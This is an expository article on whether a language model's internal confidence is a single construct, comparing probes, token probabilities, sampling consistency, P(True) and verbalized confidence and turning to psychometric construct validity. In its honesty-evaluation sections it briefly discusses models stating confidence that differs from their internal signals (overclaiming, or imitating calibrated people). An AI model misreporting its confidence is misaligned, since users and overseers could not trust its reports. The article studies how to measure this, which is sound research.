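# Is a language model's internal confidence one construct or several?

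## What could a language model's internal confidence be?

A language model's confidence is a number meant to express how sure the model is of an answer. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers infer it using several procedures, called estimators. Probe confidence is the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Token-probability confidence is a score computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. Sampling consistency is how far the model's answers agree in meaning when researchers put the same question to it many times. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. Verbalized confidence is the confidence the model outputs when asked for it, as a number or in words.

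These readings can differ widely on an ordinary question. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" Of 20 sampled answers, 18 are right, but 6 name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. The sampling consistency of acetaminophen is therefore only 0.3, which would look like a guess. When the question is about the active ingredient in Tylenol, 18 of 20 answers are again right, but all 18 name acetaminophen, so its consistency is 0.9.

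The same thing happens on the factual questions of their benchmark. The table gives average results, in percent, for one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| | Questions with one right answer | Questions with six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Sampling consistency | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Token-probability confidence | 77.6 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 75.4 |
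| Verbalized confidence | 94.8 | 92.3 |

The choice of estimator matters most in an honesty evaluation, which compares what a model states with what it believes. Suppose a model states that it is 75% sure the answer is acetaminophen. If its sampling consistency is 0.3 and its P(True) is 0.75, the same statement is overclaiming by the first measure and honest by the second.

### From hidden states to sampled answers

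A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and sampling means drawing a token at random according to them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first token drawn might be "David". The program adds that token to the text, runs the model again, and might then draw "Fincher". A second run from the same question can produce a different answer.

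A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer rewrites. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the prediction depends only on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, so all the information relevant to the prediction has to be there. A probe takes a hidden state from that layer or an earlier one as input, but not the text itself.

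The final step turns a raw score x for each token into a probability p:

p(token) = exp(x / T) / sum of exp(x / T) over all tokens

The user sets the temperature, T. Two tokens with raw scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.5. A lower temperature therefore makes sampled answers agree more, although nothing inside the model has changed. Probes, token probabilities and samples all measure the same computation at successive points, and each later measurement is affected by factors that don't affect the earlier ones.

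### What "confidence" can name

Estimators may disagree partly because they measure different things, not only because of error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no accepted formal definition of uncertainty and that different estimators may approximate different aspects of it.

Internal confidence could be an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) defined P(True) to measure this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For the headache question, P(True) should be equally close to 1 for ibuprofen and acetaminophen.

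The same paper defines P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, assessed before seeing any answer. Its true value is the share of answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct, which would be 0.9 for both drug questions. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference affects which methods researchers can use. They can adapt probes, token probabilities and verbalized confidence to score either a given statement or a question alone, but they can use agreement among fresh answers only to score the question.

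The two probabilities diverge in an experiment by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025). The researchers picked questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different prompt, for instance one written in the voice of a child with a school project. Of the answers that were now wrong, between 10% and 40% had certainty scores above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. So a model can have the right answer available and still give a wrong one with a high certainty score.

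A third sense of "confidence" is the spread of the model's answers. Semantic entropy measures this spread after grouping answers that mean the same thing. The answers to the headache question were correct but widely spread, and a model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) records a model's answers to "What is a third divided by a half?" The model divided 3 by 0.5 and got 6 instead of two-thirds, with a semantic entropy of 0.0. Spread indicates correctness only if the question has one right answer and the model's mistakes vary.

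Finally, internal confidence could be a model's readiness to stand by an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later the models saw their answer again and either gave it to a user or abstained. Verbalized confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Readiness can reasonably differ from the probability of being right, since a person who is 60% sure of an answer will give it in a pub quiz but not when testifying in court.

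### Why stated confidence stays apart

An honesty evaluation tests the model's stated confidence. If the evaluator also used stated confidence as the reference measure, the estimator that stands in for the model's belief, they would be comparing a statement with itself, and every model would pass. Whether the internal readings agree with one another is therefore a separate question from whether the stated confidence agrees with any of them. P(True) shares features with both kinds of measure. Like verbalized confidence, it requires asking the model about its answer, but it uses the probability the model assigns to "True" rather than the words the model generates.

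*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which a model's stated confidence doesn't match the agreement among its sampled answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to bring on a sneeze that will not come, its sampled answers agreed with one another and were correct (look towards sunlight), but they contained hedges such as "not completely confident". An evaluator cannot tell from this example alone whether the hedging or the agreement is misleading.

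A good track record doesn't establish that a model's stated confidence is honest. Keeling and Street cite an argument by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could give calibrated probabilities, ones that match how often it is right, just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Those probabilities would be useful to the listener, but they wouldn't report anything inside the model.

### Scoring and comparing the estimators

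Four statistics recur in this literature. Take an invented case with four answers, two of them right, and two estimators.

| Answer | Correct? | Probe confidence | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | no | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | no | 0.3 | 0.6 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here there are four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe orders three of them correctly and misorders the fourth by scoring C above B, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

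Calibration is how closely probabilities match the observed frequency of being right. If a model is right on 8 of the 10 answers that score 0.8, those scores are calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by grouping answers into bins by score, finding the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. For example, if 7 of ten answers scored 0.9 are right, and 5 of ten scored 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.15. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe had an ECE of 0.044 on a set of forecasts, compared with 0.093 for the model's verbalized confidence.

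A score can also have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If 28% of a model's answers are right, a score of 0.28 for every answer has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) report a similar case on 842 questions, 28% of them answered correctly. After recalibration, verbalized confidence had about half the ECE of sampling consistency (0.037 against 0.070) but also only half its power to separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Going from 15 bins to 10 lowered the probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034.

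Rank correlation compares two estimators with each other and leaves correctness out. Spearman's version, written ρ, is 1 when both put the answers in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. With n answers and a rank difference d for each, and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Each answer's rank in the table differs by 2 between the two estimators, so the sum of d² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Yet sampling consistency also has an AUROC of 0.75. Two estimators can predict correctness equally well and still rank the answers in largely opposite orders, so comparing their AUROCs cannot show that they measure the same thing.

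Pooling data across models and question sets can also make correlations between confidence measures misleading. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.086 between raw verbalized confidence and probe confidence across all their data. After they calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because some sets were harder than others.

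### Three hypotheses

Ghosh and colleagues observe that studies often treat the estimators as interchangeable readings of a "unified epistemic state". The first hypothesis is that there is such a state, a single latent quantity that each estimator measures with its own error. The readings could still agree only weakly. If the relations are linear and the errors independent, the correlation between two readings is the product of their correlations with the latent quantity, so readings that correlate with it at 0.8 and 0.5 will correlate with each other at only 0.4. But once the latent quantity is accounted for, the readings should have nothing more in common, and only noise should explain why one predicts an outcome that the others miss. A change in the quantity should also move them all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) frames the idea as a test of whether a single number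 is enough to reconstruct the model's various responses reasonably well.

On its own, disagreement between two confidence measures does little to show whether they measure one construct or several. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) classified answers as high or low on sampling consistency and, separately, on token-probability confidence. The two classifications disagreed on 21% to 42% of wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset. For example, when asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model may answer "politician" every time, and Llama-3-8B often did so with low token probability. That pattern looks like more than noise, but two noisy measures of a single quantity could also produce the overall rate of disagreement.

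The second hypothesis is that internal confidence is several related quantities. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) takes this view and lists predictive uncertainty, agreement across samples and stability under rewording as different aspects of a model's behaviour. If this hypothesis is right, the correlations between estimators should stay clearly below 1 even after correcting for random error. Estimators of the same quantity should agree more with each other than with estimators of the other quantities, and each quantity should predict some outcomes better than the others do.

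Kumaran tests a narrower version of this question: whether verbalized confidence has one component or more. In the first account, verbalized confidence is a noisy reading of a single truth signal, and the model abstains when the reading falls below a threshold. In the second, it also contains an independent decision component. Both accounts can explain why verbalized confidence predicts abstention better than correctness. To distinguish them, Kumaran removed the part that verbalized confidence shares with token-probability confidence. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance on correctness, which favours the second account. This result is about stated confidence, but the same method can test two internal readings.

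The third hypothesis is that the measures have no underlying quantity in common. Each procedure returns a number, and "confidence" is just the label these numbers share. If so, the numbers should shift with arbitrary details of the procedure and agree mainly where procedures share components. Verbalized confidence in small models comes close to fitting this hypothesis. Ghosh and colleagues asked five models of at most 7 billion parameters for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice to answer or pass. The correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found verbalized probabilities to be relatively good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models, so the hypothesis could hold for weak models but not for strong ones.

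It is hard to distinguish the second and third hypotheses using correlations alone. Agnimo and colleagues found that three leading estimators, all built on token probabilities, correlated with each other at 0.78 or more, while a score built on contradictions between samples was only weakly related to the other leading estimators. The estimators could be measuring two different quantities, or the three could correlate just because they all use token probabilities. To separate the hypotheses, researchers have to vary the procedure and check whether each supposed quantity still appears.

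### Can a language model have degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Whether a language model can have one depends partly on what belief is, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Representationalists look for an internal state that carries the belief, while dispositionalists define belief by its connection to behaviour. Presumably, a representationalist would first trust a probe, and a dispositionalist would first trust the model's answers and choices. When these estimates conflict, part of the reason may be that they measure what different theories count as belief.

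Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might represent whether sentences are true because this helps it predict text. They are answering the objection that a model only predicts sequences and so cannot believe anything, which they say confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains. The usual ways of eliciting human credences, bets and payments for accurate forecasts, fail on a system that cannot receive the money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose examining the model's internal representations, and would count one as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across domains and used in producing the output.

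Keeling and Street are more guarded, concluding that credences in language models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to models are literally claiming that the models have mental states that help explain their behaviour. The best argument for such states is that they would explain what models can do. It has some support, because probes can use a model's hidden states to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But this doesn't establish that the model has beliefs, since a desire whose strength happened to follow the truth would give the same probe result. Even a belief-like state need not come in degrees, as a credence does.

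The evidence for internal confidence looks weakest on coherence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni in which models' reported credences violate basic axioms of probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* answers that people's reports do too. The violations are evidence against a precise internal probability, but much weaker evidence against a rough graded state that is reported with noise.

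Even if credences exist, the estimators may not measure them. Keeling and Street object that a stated confidence is a single random sample, and that the frequency of sampled answers depends on the user's temperature and sampling rule. They think unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 would remove that distortion, but nobody has explained why a credence should show up as a frequency. Token probabilities raise a different problem because they apply to words, while credences apply to propositions. It is easy to add the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

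Researchers can study whether the estimators share a latent quantity without first settling whether that quantity is a belief. The estimators might share a quantity that nobody would call a belief, or a model might have credences that every estimator misses. An honesty evaluation, however, needs both a stable measurement and a reason to treat it as what the model believes.

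## What does each estimator compute?

An evaluator's access to a model limits which estimators they can use. Mahaut and colleagues classify estimators by whether they need the model's internals, training data or a special prompt. Some also take more compute because they need many answers to the same question.

| Estimator | Access needed | Extra runs per question | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
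| Token-probability confidence | Token probabilities | None | No |
| Sampling consistency, semantic entropy | Generated text | Usually 5 to 10 | No |
| Probe confidence | Hidden states | None after training | Yes |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One | Helpful but optional |
| Verbalized confidence | Generated text | None or one | No |

In an invented example, researchers ask a model what year construction of the Berlin Wall began and draw ten answers. Five are "1961", three are "It was 1961", one is "1962" and one is "1957". The model opens with a bare year 62.5% of the time and with "It was" the other 37.5%. In both wordings, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to 1961 and 0.1 to each of the two wrong years. Each year is a single token.

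### Token-probability confidence

The simplest score is the sequence probability. It multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × ... × p(token n | all earlier tokens)

The bare "1961" has a probability of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The tokens in "It was 1961" have probabilities of 0.375, 1 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.3. The model gives the year 1961 the same probability, 0.8, in both cases, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.3 comes only from the wording. Mahaut and colleagues consider this dependence on wording a major limitation of the method.

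Longer answers also score lower, because every factor is at most 1. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 scores only 0.36, although the model was nearly sure of every word. The usual correction, length normalisation, takes the geometric mean:

score = exp( (1/n) × sum of ln p(token i) )

"It was 1961" now scores 0.67 and the bare "1961" still scores 0.5, so the less probable wording gets the higher score. The word "was" is certain for grammatical reasons, yet it counts as much as the date. Some researchers report the reciprocal of this score, called perplexity, which is 1.5 for the first answer and 2 for the second. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that length normalisation assumes long and short answers are equally uncertain on average. The method often works in practice but has little theoretical justification.

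Both problems disappear if the question has lettered options, because the answer is then one token. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) converts the raw scores of the option letters alone to probabilities with the exponential formula, known as softmax. Suppose the model gives A (1961) a probability of 0.40, B (1962) 0.05 and C (1957) 0.05, and the other 0.5 goes to openings such as "The". Softmax over the three letters then gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

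The probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice options measure its preference among them, which is not the same as confidence that any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely.

Training a model to follow instructions also distorts these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the option probabilities of instruction-tuned models often bunch near 1, so they differ little between easy and hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with human feedback was poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations, so the original probabilities were still informative even though their values were unreliable.

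### Sampling consistency and semantic entropy

The sampling consistency of an answer is the share of K samples that mean the same thing:

consistency(answer) = (number of samples with that meaning) / K

The share is 8/10 = 0.8 for 1961 and 0.1 for 1957. Many researchers report only the largest share, which turns a score for an answer into a score for the question.

Kuhn and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. As answers to the question about the Wall, "1961" and "It was 1961" entail each other, although "1961" alone entails nothing. They test for entailment with a small language model trained to recognise it. Compared with the researchers' hand labels for 300 generations, this model was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a passage.

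Semantic entropy then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups:

H = − sum over groups of p(group) × ln p(group)

The group for 1961 contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.179, and each wrong year contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. The total is 0.64 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. Without grouping, the samples split 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises to 1.17. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

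Entropy and consistency can rank questions differently. If both wrong samples had been "1962", consistency would still be 0.8 but entropy would fall to 0.50. Entropy is also a property of the question, so a user who received "1957" and one who received "1961" would see the same 0.64. Agnimo and colleagues call this kind of question-level quantity "uncertainty" and treat a score for a single response as a proxy for it.

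The grouping step can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998", and the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. The estimate is also imprecise with only ten samples. If the true share is 0.8, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.13.

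Repeated sampling cannot expose a mistake that a model makes every time, such as answering 6 when asked to divide a third by a half. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and does not cover misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data.

### Why token probabilities and samples are not independent

At temperature 1, a sampler draws each string of tokens with exactly the probability that the product formula assigns to it. The expected share of samples in a group is therefore the summed probability of every wording in that group:

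P(group) = sum of P(wording) over all wordings in the group

For 1961 the sum is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the same as the sampling consistency, though the match is exact only because the example is simplified. Sampling estimates this sum, which nobody can compute directly because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length, as Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

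Sampling consistency and token-probability confidence are both computed from the same probability distribution. Some correlation between them is therefore arithmetic and would appear even if the distribution had nothing to do with confidence. When a model picks a lettered option without reasoning first, sampling at temperature 1 only gives a noisier estimate of a probability that the evaluator could have read directly. The standard form of semantic entropy depends even more closely on token probabilities, because it uses them to weight each group of answers with the same meaning. A "discrete" variant uses only counts, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

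The identity holds only if the sampler doesn't change the model's distribution, and many studies use samplers that do. Ghosh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which would raise the expected consistency of the answer 1961 from 0.80 to 0.87. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but sampled only from the most likely tokens, which removes some rare answers.

### What changes when a model reasons first

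A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the total probability of an answer as a sum over all the traces that the model might have produced:

P(answer) = sum over traces of P(trace) × P(answer | trace)

Sampling consistency estimates the left-hand side, because every sample comes with its own trace. Token-probability confidence, when computed on the answer's tokens, gives P(answer | trace) for the one trace the model wrote.

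Suppose a model is equally likely to follow either of two reasoning traces. After the first, it assigns probability 0.99 to answer A and 0.01 to answer B, and after the second, the reverse. An evaluator who runs the model once and reads the answer's token probability will get 0.99, whichever trace came up. An evaluator who samples many runs will find A about half the time, since 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Both results are correct, but the token probability measures the model's confidence in an answer given one trace, while sampling measures how often the model reaches that answer across traces.

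Including the trace in the product does not help. A 500-token trace with an average token probability of 0.9 has a sequence probability of about 10⁻²³, and nearly all of that reflects how the working is phrased. Averaging the token probability of A over many traces would recover 0.5, but that requires sampling. The two readings differ only on questions where different traces lead to different answers.

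In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found this effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared one model without a prompt to reason step by step, the same model with that prompt, and a related model trained to reason. The table shows the rank correlation between each of three scores and correctness on visual mathematics problems.

| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
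|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the answer | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Share of answers that are right | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |

The model got better at the task, but its token probabilities no longer indicated which answers were right. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the trace, which usually contains a conclusion before the answer begins, so the answer's tokens are predictable whether or not the conclusion is correct.

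They tested the explanation on another set of image questions by blanking out the predicted answer wherever it appeared in the trace and rescoring the same answer. The correlation between sequence probability and correctness rose from 0.12 to 0.38, the level it had without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.16. This is fairly direct evidence that mentions of the answer in the trace inflate the score.

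Reasoning did not always raise the correlation for sampling consistency, though. On a pet-breed identification task, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, that correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.15. The correlation for sequence probability fell much further, from 0.40 to 0.08.

### Probe confidence

To build a probe, researchers run the model on a set of questions and save one hidden state for each. They attach a label to each question, such as 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Then they fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state, usually by logistic regression:

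probe confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, and w is an equally long list of weights. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. When w · h + b is 0, the confidence is 0.5, and when it is 1.39, the confidence is 0.8. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model.

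Researchers must also choose a layer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that early layers generally work poorly and that whether middle or late layers work better depends on the dataset. They used layer 18 of 32 in most of their experiments. Mahaut and colleagues used layer 24, with a small neural network instead of logistic regression.

The token position determines what the hidden state can contain. Kossen and colleagues tried both the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. At the end of the question, the model has not yet written an answer or, if it is a reasoning model, a trace, so the probe scores the question. Ashok and May's probe read the hidden state before the model began writing an explanation, yet it predicted better than chance which option the model would choose afterward. A probe placed just before the answer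 reads a state that already reflects one particular trace, and is subject to the same effect as the token probability.

The label matters more than either choice, because a probe learns to estimate whatever the label records. Researchers describe all of the following probes as measures of confidence, uncertainty or truthfulness.

| Label | What a high output means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer was correct | The model will probably get this question right | Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) |
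| Sampled answers disagreed | The model's answers will probably vary | Kossen and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues |
| A given statement is true | This statement is probably true | Mahaut and colleagues' probe for statements |
| The model stated high confidence | The model will probably say that it is sure | Ashok and May |

Kadavath and colleagues relay an example from Owain Evans that shows how far the labels can diverge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time even if it picks at random. In that case, a perfect correctness probe would output 0.75, while a perfect consistency probe would indicate that the answers vary widely.

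Statement probes also differ in their training labels. Mahaut and colleagues took true sentences such as "Victor Hugo was born in France" and made false ones by swapping in another country. The model never answers a question, so the labels carry no information about its performance. *Not One Belief* (2026) traces this approach to work by Azaria and Mitchell and by Marks and Tegmark, and warns that a probe can learn the task itself without revealing what the hidden states encode.

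Kossen and colleagues argue for training probes on consistency labels. They reason that a model's hidden states should reflect how much its answers vary, because that is a fact about the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Their consistency probes predicted errors on new tasks better than correctness probes did. Ashok and May's results are consistent with this argument, since their probes could predict many kinds of behaviour but failed to predict when a model would choose a wrong option.

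*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) shows that a consistency label can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B, one of the models tested, gave the same answer every time to many trivia questions, so these answers had a semantic entropy of 0 whether they were right or wrong. A correctness probe gave them a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. A probe trained to reproduce semantic entropy would have been trained to give them all the same score.

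That advantage may not hold everywhere. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a probe on reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the probe did not detect wrong answers that the models gave consistently. It read the hidden state after the reasoning trace, just before the answer, while Phillips and colleagues read it at the prompt. That might explain the different results, but the models and questions also differed.

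Two weaknesses affect probes whatever their label. The first is that they often fail on unfamiliar material. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task of completing the last word of a passage. Adding that task and two others to the training data raised the second figure to 0.85. (P(IK) is a heavier method than most probes, since the researchers retrained the whole model along with the classifier. They labelled each question using 30 sampled answers.)

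A probe can also score well just by recognising hard questions. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a random difficulty, generated ten right or wrong answers to each based on that difficulty, and scored every answer by its question's difficulty alone. This estimator ignores the answers, yet it had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration.

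Real probes show signs of the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict consistency and compared them with a classifier that used only which words the question contained. At the first layer where a probe became informative, it did no better than the word-based classifier in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions. Probes at later layers did better. In one of those tests, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the word-based classifier.

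A stricter test compares different answers to the same question, so that difficulty cannot help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of difficulty in comparisons across questions, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In related work, Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly capable models and found that a model's P(IK) predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other model's. So probes pick up something beyond difficulty, but we can't tell how much from a high AUROC across questions.

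### P(True)

For P(True), the evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of "(A)". Some researchers ask for "yes" or "no" instead, and divide by the total so that other possible replies don't count:

P(True) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. This is still a token probability, but it is for a judgement about the answer, so the answer's wording and length no longer directly affect the score. Each answer is judged separately, so the scores for 1961, 1962 and 1957 need not add up to 1, unlike their sampling consistencies.

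P(True)'s main weakness is that it depends on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 such examples to the prompt improved calibration considerably. They also found that models evaluate their own answers less accurately than answers written by people, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own samples as plausible.

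One version of P(True) partly measures sampling consistency. Kadavath and colleagues improved the scores on short-answer tasks by listing several sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. In the Berlin Wall example, the model would read "1961" eight times before judging whether 1961 is true. Farquhar and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues both used versions of this prompt as their P(True) baseline. A correlation between that score and semantic entropy is hard to interpret because an evaluator could compute the entropy from the same sampled answers the model has seen.

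### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is the score a model states when asked, rescaled if necessary. Zhang and colleagues ask for a score from 0 to 10 and divide it by 10. The method works on any model that produces text, so it is often the only estimator available for commercial systems.

Models' stated confidence scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In Zhang and colleagues' data, small models without instruction tuning often gave 8 or 10 regardless of the question, and such scores cannot be used to rank answers. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt changed the models' stated confidence but did not bring it closer to their token probabilities.

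A model's stated confidence can also conflict with its behavior. When Ghosh and colleagues used the 0-to-100 scale with small models, 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Their answer-or-pass prompt offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that was 90% sure should always answer. But the models passed 26.8% of the time on questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

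## How does psychometrics test whether measures share one construct?

The estimators compute different things, but they may still measure the same quantity, just as a hand and a mercury thermometer both respond to temperature. Psychologists often have to decide whether two procedures measure the same attribute, because they study attributes, such as anxiety and intelligence, that they can't observe directly. To decide, they use methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement.

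### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers assume people have and expect test performance to reflect. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct researchers take them to measure.

They needed the idea because many attributes have no criterion, meaning an accepted standard to check a test against. An employer can check a test meant to predict job performance by comparing its scores with how people later perform. Anxiety has no such criterion, and neither does a language model's confidence. Correctness is a criterion for scores meant to predict errors, so AUROC is a fair way to judge how well they do that. AUROC can't show whether a score measures confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong.

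Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and measuring a construct with an imaginary test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Researchers could use the test to predict sweating, but this correlation doesn't show that it measures anxiety, since ambitious students might also sweat at the news. To decide between the two interpretations, researchers can check how the test correlates with other measures. Test X correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers, but hardly at all with vocational aims. Anxiety fits this pattern better than ambition does.

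Cronbach and Meehl called the laws that connect a construct with other constructs and with observations its nomological network. Two procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists use the word "temperature" for both the sun and a gas in a room because one theory covers both, even though they measure the two in entirely different ways. The network for a language model's confidence contains few laws so far. It might include that a model is right more often and abstains less when it is confident, and that good evidence makes it more confident, but no theory specifies how strong these relations are.

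The same paper warns against treating one fallible measure as the standard for the others. Suppose four tests of rigidity and a psychiatrist's ratings all correlate positively. Calling the ratings the criterion and the tests predictors would be arbitrary, and the better conclusion is that all five reflect some common factor. Studies that judge a probe by how well it reproduces semantic entropy make the same arbitrary choice, unless they have a separate reason to trust semantic entropy more than the probe. A newer measure can also replace the original standard. People first judged thermometers by their agreement with the sense of touch, but came to trust thermometers more because different observers got the same reading and melting points came out constant.

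Cronbach and Meehl list several kinds of evidence besides correlations. Researchers can compare groups that ought to differ, watch how people arrive at their answers, or intervene and see whether the scores change. In one study they cite, patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on a maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests, and the psychologist concluded that the maze was the better measure of planning. The way a score is calculated can also be evidence. Many studies had scored empathy by how well a judge predicted another person's questionnaire answers, but a mathematical analysis showed that the score also depended on how the judge saw people in general. Similarly, token probabilities and sampling consistency agree partly because of how researchers compute them.

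Two measures of one construct should correlate. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if the measures don't correlate, that result alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the first measure, the second or the idea of the construct.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

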